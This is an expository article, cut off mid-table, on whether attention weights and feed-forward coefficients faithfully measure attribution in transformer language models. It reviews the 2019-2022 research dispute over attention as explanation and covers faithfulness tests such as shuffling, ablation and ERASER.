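# Attention weights and feed-forward coefficients as measures of attribution in language models: do they track causal influence?

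## What attention weights and feed-forward coefficients are, and what a faithful attribution must do

An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input, or one component of a neural network, contributed to a given output. Developers use attributions to trace errors, and researchers use them to work out how a model arrives at its predictions. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Every run of a transformer produces attention weights and feed-forward coefficients, and people often read both as attributions. Attention weights set the proportions in which one position in a text draws on the positions before it. Feed-forward coefficients are the activations of neurons, the small units that make up the other main part of each layer. Whether either can be read as an attribution depends on what it does in the computation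 and on what it means to contribute to an output.

### The two sums

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. At every position, the model keeps a running total that starts as the token's vector, and each layer adds its output to this total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the only way later layers receive the results of earlier ones.

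Each layer has an attention part, in which several attention heads work in parallel, and a feed-forward part. Only the heads carry information from one position to another. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes this structure formally. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each candidate next token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

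A head at position $i$ computes a query vector from that position and a key vector from each position $j$ up to and including $i$. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, scales the results and passes them through a softmax. The outcome is a set of attention weights $a_{ij}$, each between 0 and 1, that add up to 1. Separately, the head computes a value vector $v_j$ from each position. Its output is

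$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O v_j ,$$

where $W_O$ is a matrix that training has fixed. The weight $a_{ij}$ comes from queries and keys, whereas $W_O v_j$ comes from different matrices altogether. Elhage and colleagues accordingly treat the choice of positions and the content that the head moves as separable operations. It follows that a large weight can multiply a tiny vector. Suppose that a head gives one position a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and that the vectors $W_O v_j$ at these positions have lengths 0.1 and 4. The first position then adds a vector of length 0.09 to the output and the second a vector of length 0.4. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this point against a large body of work that had analysed attention by its weights alone.

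The feed-forward layer has a similar form. For a residual stream vector $x$ (after a rescaling step that most models apply first), its output is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_k m_k\, u_k , \qquad m_k = f(w_k \cdot x).$$

Here $w_k$ is the input vector of neuron $k$, $u_k$ is its output vector, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The coefficient $m_k$ is how much of $u_k$ the neuron adds to the residual stream. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treat each neuron as an entry in a memory and stress that the coefficients are not normalised, so they need not add up to one, and one can grow without any other shrinking. In the 16-layer model they studied, which had 4,096 neurons per layer, a typical input gave between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer a coefficient above zero,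 so the sum had hundreds of nonzero terms. The coefficients in that model could not be negative, but several newer activation functions allow negative ones.

Each proxy is one factor in a product. A feed-forward coefficient multiplies the neuron's output vector $u_k$, which is the same for every text, so anyone with access to the model's weights can look it up once. An attention weight multiplies $W_O v_j$, which changes with the text, so an analyst has to compute it for each input.

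### Why people read the factors as importance

The model already computes attention weights and feed-forward coefficients when it runs, so using them requires no extra computation. Attention also gives exactly one number per position, which makes it easy to print a sentence with the heavily weighted words in darker shades. Early examples encouraged this use of the weights. In the translation model for which Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues developed attention, the weights often linked a word to its translation, and a reader could check the links by eye. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) lists later authors who used the weights to explain neural networks before 2019, when the claim that attention explains predictions came under attack.

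The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one whether or not any earlier position holds anything useful to the head. This makes the weights look like shares of credit, but the sum is the same however much the head contributed.

Convenience is a weaker reason to use attention weights for attribution than it seems. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that a gradient, which can also score input words, takes one line of code in a standard framework and only one additional backward pass. They suspect that people interpret attention in terms of input words partly because there happens to be one weight for each. In a model with many layers, the weights correspond only loosely to input words, because the vector at each position has usually taken in information from other tokens before a later head uses it.

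A high feed-forward coefficient means that the neuron was active and added something to the sum above, but we can't tell from the sum whether what it added affected a particular output.

### Faithful and plausible

An attribution can convince people and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. Their companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that plausibility depends neither on faithfulness nor on whether the prediction was correct.

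The difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one matters in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but they could not learn from the highlights how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of the explanation. Likewise, if an attention head puts its weight on the words a person would have underlined, the attention map is plausible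 but not necessarily faithful.

They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any interpretation simplifies the model, so someone will always find an input on which the two disagree, and every method would fail a test that required faithfulness on all inputs. It is more useful to know how faithful an attribution is for a particular model, task or kind of input. This seems right, and it makes a yes-or-no verdict on attention weights or feed-forward coefficients unlikely. But judging the degree of faithfulness requires a measure of what actually influenced the output, and "influence" has more than one meaning.

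### Direct and total effect

An attribution may concern input tokens (did the word "France" lead the model to answer "Paris"?) or components (which heads and neurons produced that answer?). A feed-forward coefficient belongs to a component at one position. An attention weight is assigned by a head to a position, so people have used attention weights for both kinds of attribution. Evidence about whether they work for one kind does not establish whether they work for the other.

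For components there is a further choice. The residual stream is a sum, and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so the logit of a token $w$ also breaks up into a sum with one term per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, derive the terms. If $U_w$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for $w$, and $n$ is the final position, then

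$$\text{neuron } k:\; m_k\,(u_k \cdot U_w), \qquad \text{one head's path from position } j:\; a_{nj}\,(W_O v_j \cdot U_w).$$

Such a term is the component's direct effect, the part of its influence that reaches the logits without passing through later layers. The model rescales the residual stream just before the unembedding by a factor that depends on the whole sum, so the breakdown is exact only if the analyst holds this factor fixed. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so researchers often subtract the average logit first or look at the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens.

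The direct effect omits everything that a component does by way of other components. A neuron at an earlier position in the text has no direct effect at all on the next token, however large its coefficient, because only a head can carry its output to the final position. To include such routes one needs the total effect: change the component, recompute all later layers, and record the change in the output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define both quantities in the language of causal models. The total effect of replacing a component's output $c$ with some other value $\tilde c$ is

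$$\mathrm{TE} = f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(c = \tilde c)) - f(x),$$

where $f$ is the logit of interest and "do" stands for the replacement. For the direct effect, one makes the same replacement but resets every other component to its original value.

McGrath and colleagues measured both effects on factual prompts in a language model of 7 billion parameters. The two measures disagreed in most layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one might expect it to be larger because removing a component should also damage whatever depends on it. Early layers were an exception, with large total effects and almost no direct ones. A direct effect can vanish from the total when a later layer cancels it. Suppose the output is $y = x + g(x)$, where $g$ stands for a later layer. If $g(x) = -x$, the output is zero whatever $x$ is, so $x$ has a direct effect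 but no total effect. Partial cancellation is common. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, because changes later in the model make up the other 0.3.

The direct effect measures what the component itself added to the score, and the total effect measures what would have happened without the component. Neither is the one true effect, and a proxy may do well by one standard and badly by the other.

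### Four ways to measure influence

Leave-one-out applies the idea of a total effect to input tokens. It scores token $i$ by the change in output when that token alone is removed,

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

and takes $n+1$ runs of the model for a text of $n$ tokens. Some researchers delete the token, others set its vector to zero. The result is easy to interpret, with two reservations. The shortened text may be unlike anything the model met in training, and when two tokens carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, so that both score zero.

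Gradient attribution scores token $i$ by how the output $f$ responds to small changes in the token's vector $x_i$. The length of the gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f$ measures how sensitive the output is to the token. The gradient's dot product with $x_i$ estimates how much the token contributed to the output, which Bastings and Filippova call saliency to distinguish it from sensitivity. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score all tokens. However, a gradient describes the function only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. For example, the gradient of $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ is zero at $x = 3$, but setting $x$ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

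Integrated gradients, a method by Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with this saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $b$ to the real one:

$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 along the first third of the line and 0 afterwards. The score is $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, the full change in output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on the baseline. They also depend on the choice of baseline, and several are reasonable, such as all zeros or a row of mask tokens.

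Ablation replaces a component's output and measures the total effect. The replacement can be zeros, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on another input (resample ablation). The choice matters especially for coefficients. Setting neuron $k$ to zero subtracts $m_k u_k$ from the residual stream, whereas setting it to its average $\bar m_k$ subtracts $(m_k - \bar m_k)\, u_k$. A neuron whose coefficient is 5 on every input can therefore look important under zero ablation, but it will have no effect under mean ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares the variants on a common scale, using pairs of true and false statements. A neuron's normal value on a statement is +1, its value on the opposite statement is −1, and the midpoint, which carries no information about which of the two is true, is 0. Zero and mean ablation fall at different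 points on this scale depending on the prompt, so two experiments that both report "ablating" a neuron may have removed quite different amounts of signal.

None of the four is a neutral standard. Ferrando and colleagues cite several comparisons in which popular methods of scoring input tokens gave conflicting results.

For direct effects, the algebra shows when a proxy will work. Ranking neurons by $m_k$ gives the same order as ranking them by $m_k (u_k \cdot U_w)$ if the second factor is positive and about equal for all of them, or if it tends to rise with the first. A corresponding condition applies to the attention weights of a single head. For total effects, a change has to pass through later nonlinear layers, so only experiments on trained models can show when ranking tokens, heads or neurons by one factor agrees with ranking them by their effect.

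## The dispute over attention in text classifiers, 2019 to 2022

Researchers first ran such experiments on attention weights in 2019, using text classifiers much smaller and simpler than today's language models. Most of the classifiers sorted English texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. The results provide little direct evidence about large transformers, but many of the arguments for and against using attention as a measure of attribution come from this dispute, as do several tests that later researchers adopted.

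### One attention layer over a recurrent encoder

The typical model in the dispute begins with an encoder, a bidirectional LSTM. This is a recurrent network that reads the text word by word, once forwards and once backwards, and produces a vector $h_t$, the hidden state, for each word. An attention layer then scores the hidden states, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_t$ that sum to one. Finally, a linear classifier takes the weighted sum of the hidden states and computes a logit, which the model converts into a probability. With two classes,

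$$z = \theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b = \sum_t \alpha_t z_t , \qquad z_t = \theta \cdot h_t + b ,$$

where $\theta$ and $b$ are the trained parameters of the classifier and $z_t$ is the logit that the model would give if word $t$ had all the weight. The output is thus a weighted average of the $z_t$. If these are about the same for every word, the weights can make hardly any difference to the prediction.

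The LSTM mixes information between words, as transformer layers do, so the hidden state at "the" may contain a good deal about the rest of the review. A heat map of the attention weights may therefore be an incomplete account of what the model used, though it looks complete because the whole text has only one set of weights.

### Correlations, shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

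For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient size, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. This statistic is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. On IMDB, a set of film reviews averaging 179 words, the mean $\tau$ was 0.37. Ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on a little over two thirds of the pairs, compared with half by chance. With leave-one-out in place of gradients, $\tau$ was 0.30. When the task was to tell baseball posts from hockey posts, $\tau$ with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

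Attention weights correlated much more strongly with gradients when the same kind of attention layer used an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately, instead of a recurrent one. The correlation was 0.65 on IMDB and about the same on the baseball and hockey posts. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the weaker correlations, because its hidden states mix information across words, while a heat map shows each weight as if it belonged to a single word.

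Jain and Wallace acknowledge that $\tau$ could be low because a long review contains many words that hardly matter, and the order of those words is mostly noise. They reply that this noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet that correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation of either measure with attention. The reply is good but incomplete because, as they concede, attention could still agree with the other measures on the few most important words.

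In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights affected a classifier's predictions. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. For one negative review with a large weight on the word "waste", the predicted probability changed by a median of 0.006. The change was also small for many other texts, even when one word had a large share of the attention.

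They also searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the original ones that leave the prediction almost unchanged. In simplified form, the search for a text solves

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\alpha)| \le 0.01 .$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted probability and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that do not overlap. For many texts the search came close to this maximum. In the review above, it moved the attention from "waste" to words such as "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace concluded that a heat map of the original weights was misleading, since "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction.

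The one clear exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where attention weights did carry information about influence. Shuffling the weights in positive cases changed the prediction a lot, and adversarial weights were hard to find. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are almost enough to make the diagnosis, so that the prediction falls when the model gives them too little weight.

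The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. It calls attention's ability to explain predictions questionable at best, especially with a complex encoder, and warns that gradient and leave-one-out measures are not ground truth either.

### Removing hidden states until the label changes

A second study from 2019, Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test. They left out the encoder and tested only whether the weights rank the hidden states by their effect on the classifier. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the classifier on the new weighted sum. Without the rescaling, the sum would shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur in training.

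A little algebra shows what this test measures. If $s = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$ is the original sum, then removing hidden state $i$ changes it by

$$s' - s = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(s - h_i) .$$

The change grows with the weight and with the distance between $h_i$ and the weighted average of all the hidden states, so a hidden state with a large weight has little effect if it is close to that average.

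Serrano and Smith trained classifiers with five or ten classes on four datasets, one of questions sorted by topic and three of reviews sorted by rating. Some models applied attention to all words at once. Others applied it to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences, and for these the tests used only the attention over sentences. Some models had a recurrent encoder, some had a convolutional encoder, which limited each word's vector to information from nearby words, and some had no encoder.

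Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. In the exceptions, the two weights tended to be close, which supports attention as a measure of influence. But in many cases the two removals had nearly the same effect, even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4. In the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, between 84% and 90% of texts kept their label whichever of the two sentences was removed. This is surprising because these models typically spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer.

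In their main experiment, Serrano and Smith removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the ranking by attention weight with a random ranking, a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and a ranking by the product of gradient and weight. Attention did better than the random ranking but often much worse than the other two. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts for which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those for which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

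The algebra helps explain this result. With a linear classifier, the gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ depends on how strongly $h_i$ favours the predicted class over the others, a factor the attention weight does not include. Serrano and Smith do not claim that either gradient-based ranking is optimal. An optimal ranking would begin with the smallest set of items whose removal changes the label, and finding that set would require searching all subsets. But a ranking that often needs more removals than another often fails to find that set.

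The results also depended on the encoder. With recurrent encoders over whole texts, the predicted label often didn't change until a large part of the hidden states had been removed, even though most of the attention was on a few of them. The label changed much sooner with convolutional encoders, and sooner still without an encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention generally ranked items about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith infer that the recurrent network spreads evidence from a few informative words over many hidden states. They conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, a more careful claim than that it is no explanation at all.

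### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing but disputed their conclusions from the shuffled and adversarial weights.

One objection is that attention is "not a primitive", because a trained component computes the weights from the hidden states, and the encoder, attention layer and classifier have learned to work together. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights separately for each text. They never produced a model that would compute these adversarial weights itself, so it is unclear what the weights would explain.

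The other objection is that attention may provide one explanation among several, so an alternative explanation does not make the original one wrong. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that alternatives are bound to exist in a binary classifier, because the model reduces the 179 hidden states of an average review to a single number, and many weightings produce the same number.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on two-class LSTM classifiers. For the first, they trained models that gave every hidden state equal weight. They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. F1 fell from 0.964 with learned attention to 0.960 with equal weights on a news dataset, from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. They dropped the news and newsgroup tasks from the later tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation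 if you don't need it".

Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies without an adversary. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short sentences labelled by sentiment, the weights were surprisingly stable. On the diabetes task, the weights for negative cases already varied widely between models, so Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights are less impressive for those cases.

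For their third test, they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, and made it use attention weights from elsewhere. If attention weights pick out useful words, they should help even a classifier without context. The F1 scores were as follows.

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
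| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights beat equal weights on all four tasks and also beat the weights that the simple classifier learned for itself. Adversarial weights did much worse, except on the anemia task. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception to that dataset's large share of positive cases and to the small number of telling words in such records, which make a good set of weights hard to replace.

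The adversarial LSTM in the last row comes from the fourth test. This time the adversary was a complete model, trained to copy the predictions of the original while moving its attention elsewhere on all texts at once. For each text, its training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) ,$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original model. TVD is the distance between their predictions, KL is a measure of how different their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference in attention counts. With $\lambda = 0$, the copy's attention on IMDB stayed close to the original, at an average divergence (JSD) of 0.043, although nothing in the loss rewarded this. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the divergence rose to 0.615, close to the maximum, while F1 was 0.905, no worse than the original model's score.

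Such adversaries were harder to obtain than the text-by-text search had suggested, and on most tasks their predictions changed more as their attention diverged further from the original model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter still confirm that adversarial attention exists for LSTM models on some tasks. They say this should caution anyone who expects attention to provide the one true account of how a model connects inputs to outputs.

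### Which argument defeats which claim

The correlation result still stands, since Wiegreffe and Pinter accept it. Its strength as evidence depends on whether agreement with gradients and leave-one-out measures is a good test of faithfulness.

Jain and Wallace also claimed that an adversarial heat map is as good an explanation as the original. The argument that attention is not a primitive refutes their first support for this claim, because weights that no model computes cannot be a faithful account of any model. The complete adversary restores part of that support by showing that two working models can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention. But the adversary is a different model with different hidden states, so each model's weights could still be faithful to its own computation.

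The shuffling result is harder to dismiss, because any ablation replaces an internal value with one the model would not have computed for that input, and researchers accept ablation as a way to learn what an output depends on. Bastings and Filippova describe a stricter objection by Christopher Grimsley and colleagues, who argue that no one can intervene on attention in a deep network without changing other variables. In these classifiers, however, the hidden states stay the same when a researcher overwrites the weights, so the objection is weaker here than in a model with many attention layers.

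The reply that several explanations can coexist is only a limited defense of attention heat maps. It is fair when two words each suffice for the prediction and the heat map marks only one of them. But darker shading also indicates that one word is more important than another. If swapping the two words' attention weights doesn't change the prediction, that ranking needs other support.

Attention weights can accurately measure how much each hidden state contributes directly to a prediction while being useless for measuring the effect of removing it. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) computed the prediction that each hidden state would produce alone. In their example sentence, most words, including neutral ones, gave nearly the same probability as the whole text. On news articles, the average probability over words in correctly classified texts was 0.887 for a standard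 model. If every hidden state had exactly the same output $z_t$ before weighting, its direct contribution $\alpha_t z_t$ would be proportional to its attention weight $\alpha_t$, so attention would rank these contributions perfectly. Yet shuffling the weights or removing a hidden state would change nothing. The weights are also a poor guide to which words matter, because a neutral word's hidden state can support the prediction this strongly only if it holds evidence from elsewhere in the text.

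If a model does nearly as well when trained with equal attention weights, there is little reason to expect its learned weights to explain much, so negative results from such cases have limited scope. However, a trained classifier may still rely on its weights. On IMDB, F1 fell by about 2 points (on a scale of 100) when Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model with equal weights from the start, but by 10 points when Tutek and Šnajder imposed equal weights on a similar model after training. The trained classifier relied on its weights even though another classifier could do nearly as well without them, which supports the point that the parts of a model learn to work together.

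The effect of changing attention weights also depends on the task. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Shikhar Vashishth and colleagues in which random weights hardly affected text classification, but equal weights badly damaged a translation model. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues interpreted attention as working much like a gate on each hidden state when the input is a single text. Results from single-text classifiers may therefore understate what attention does in other models.

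The simple classifier in the table shows that the LSTM's weights contain information about which words are useful for the task, which is a different and weaker claim than faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe this information as independent of the model, but an attribution has to describe what a particular model did. The adversarial LSTM scored 0.905 on IMDB, while a classifier without context scored only 0.700 when given the adversarial LSTM's weights. The adversarial LSTM had presumably stored the evidence in the hidden states it attended to, regardless of which words were at those positions. The lower score shows that its weights work poorly in another classifier, but not whether they are faithful to the adversarial LSTM.

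### Training attention to be faithful

If mixing in the encoder is the problem, changing the training might solve it. Tutek and Šnajder observe that nothing in a classification task rewards the encoder for preserving information about each word. They tried several remedies, including an extra term in the training loss that keeps each hidden state close to the vector $e_t$ of its own word:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2 ,$$

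where $T$ is the length of the text and $\delta$ sets the strength of the term. Another remedy made the model guess randomly masked words in addition to classifying the text.

After this training, the predictions depended more on the attention weights. On IMDB with additive attention, the form that Jain and Wallace mainly reported, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points in the standard model, 43.3 points with the tying term, and 26.5 points with masked words. With the original weights, F1 was only slightly lower than the standard model's 88.3, at 87.1 with tying and 87.5 with masking. Masking was less reliable than tying. With dot-product attention, the form that transformers use, shuffling lowered F1 on IMDB less in the masked-word model than in the standard model.

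Preliminary tests with deeper encoders are less encouraging. On IMDB, shuffling the attention weights lowered the standard model's score by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. Tutek and Šnajder had not tuned the deeper models and advise caution, but the trend suggests that attention weights matter less when more layers mix information across tokens before the attention layer.

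A prediction passes the shuffling test if it depends on the attention weights, but passing is not enough to show that the weights are faithful. Tutek and Šnajder say that their remedy is not sufficient and that a single bad explanation could have consequences where people use it to make decisions. They also define faithful attention as falling mostly on words that a human reader would judge relevant to the task. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is plausibility rather than faithfulness.

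Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, instead changed the weighted sum. They gave every word in the vocabulary a learned score $s_x$ that does not depend on context, and multiplied it into the sum:

$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t\, s_{x_t}\, h_t .$$

They tried three ways of computing the score, with five encoders and five datasets. One encoder was BERT, a transformer, with a separate attention layer on top. To test faithfulness, they removed words from the input itself and measured how often, or how soon, the label changed.

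The gains came mostly from rankings that multiply the weight by its gradient. With additive attention and the simplest version of the score, the share of words that had to be removed before the label changed fell from 32% to 17% for these rankings, but only from 44% to 39% for rankings by attention weight alone. Removing just the word with the highest weight changed the label in 7.3% of texts, compared with 8.4% before the modification, so by this measure the raw weights got slightly worse. This makes sense because the new score helps select words, and a heat map of $\alpha_t$ alone leaves that score out.

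Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their best ranking outperformed leave-one-out, integrated gradients and another gradient method in 40 of 50 comparisons, but they applied those three methods to models without the new score. Because both the method and the model changed, the comparison does not show that attention is the better method for any one model.

Other attempts had mixed results too. Bastings and Filippova describe a training objective by Akash Kumar Mohankumar and colleagues that makes hidden states within a text less alike. After this training, removing highly weighted states changed the label more easily. Jain and Wallace had hoped that sparse attention, which gives most words a weight of exactly zero, would be more transparent. Bibal and colleagues report that Clara Meister and colleagues later found that making attention sparser generally weakened its correlation with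 other attribution methods.

Training can also make attention weights a misleading guide to which words a model uses. Danish Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little weight on chosen words and showed that the models still used those words for their predictions. A developer could use this method to hide a model's reliance on, for example, words that indicate a person's gender.

### Information in the attended states

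Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tested whether the hidden states with large attention weights also have the most mutual information with the output. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

They sorted each text's hidden states by attention weight and pooled the states at each rank across all texts. Because mutual information is hard to estimate for continuous vectors, they grouped the vectors into 50 to 200 clusters and used the cluster labels instead. They compared the order of the mutual information values with the order of the average attention weights, using a version of Kendall's $\tau$ that counts mistakes among the largest weights more heavily.

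Bidirectional LSTMs with additive attention consistently gave a positive correlation. Dot-product attention tended to do worse. When attention weights were nearly equal, their ranking did not match the ranking by information, so small differences in a heat map are weak evidence.

Wen and colleagues' result is limited evidence in favour of attention. They compared ranks across a whole dataset, so a positive correlation does not show that the weights are right for a particular text. A hidden state can also contain information that the classifier does not need from that state because it is available elsewhere. The pattern also held in adversarial models of the kind that Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that attention is robust. But the encoder may instead move information to wherever the attention goes. The highly weighted states would then be informative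 in both the original and the adversarial model, although the two heat maps mark different words.

### Why use attention at all?

In 2020, Bastings and Filippova gave good reasons to question whether the dispute was about the right thing. They argued that papers on attention as explanation rarely state the goal of the explanation or its intended user. Most imply that the goal is to find the input words that mattered most for a prediction, and that the user is a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods, such as gradients, integrated gradients and leave-one-out, exist for this purpose. They usually take into account the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one step in it. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients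 enough to use them as the standard could simply use them instead of attention.

The argument is hard to rebut for this goal and this user. If attention agreed well with the other method, it could at most replace one that already takes little compute, and if it agreed poorly, it would be a bad replacement. Even in translation, where attention first seemed to show which words correspond, Bastings and Filippova cite a study by Shuoyang Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods aligned words better than attention did.

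The argument does not extend to every use of attention. Bastings and Filippova consider understanding what attention does inside a model a legitimate research goal, and a different user may need something other than faithfulness. They cite a study by Julia Strout and colleagues in which people completed a task faster with attention maps from a model supervised on where to attend than with random maps or maps from a model without that supervision.

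The argument also does not establish that saliency methods are faithful, and Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some are unreliable. Even accurate scores for single words would leave out how the words interact. In "not good", for instance, a developer cannot see from either word's score alone that the model has combined the two.

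## How faithfulness is tested, and how the tests can mislead

In the dispute over text classifiers, researchers shuffled weights, removed hidden states, compared rankings and trained adversaries. They reached different conclusions partly because these tests measure different things. Jacovi and Goldberg traced tests of faithfulness to three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they use the same reasoning process, so a method is unfaithful if it gives different interpretations of models that make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial LSTM is a test of this type. The second is that a model reasons similarly whenever its inputs and decisions are similar. This assumption makes an adversarial heat map for a single text look damaging. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. Heat maps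 and tests that erase words both depend on this assumption.

### Erasing words

If an attribution picks out the words that led to a prediction, then deleting those words should change the prediction, and keeping only those words should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven English datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Let $r$ be the set of words that an attribution method selects, and let $f$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text $x$. Then

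$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

Removing the selected words should weaken the prediction, so comprehensiveness should be high. Sufficiency should be low because those words alone should support nearly the same prediction.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 that "a dull film with poor acting" is negative. Deleting "dull" and "poor" lowers the probability to 0.55, and keeping only these two words gives 0.92. An attribution that selects both words therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.03, which are good scores. An attribution that selects only "dull" still has a good sufficiency of 0.07, because "dull" alone gives 0.88. But its comprehensiveness is only 0.02, because "poor" remains when "dull" is deleted and the probability falls only to 0.93. Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean either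 that the selected word was unimportant or that another word carries the same evidence.

Attention weights and gradients score every word instead of selecting a few, so a deletion test needs a cut-off to determine which words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues avoided relying on a single cut-off by deleting the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaging the results. This average summarises a deletion curve, which plots the model's output against the share of the input deleted in ranked order. If the ranking is good, the curve falls early.

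DeYoung and colleagues computed these averages for classifiers that put an LSTM and an attention layer on top of the transformer BERT. They compared attention weights with gradients, random scores and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on many altered copies of the text. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
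|---|---|---|---|---|
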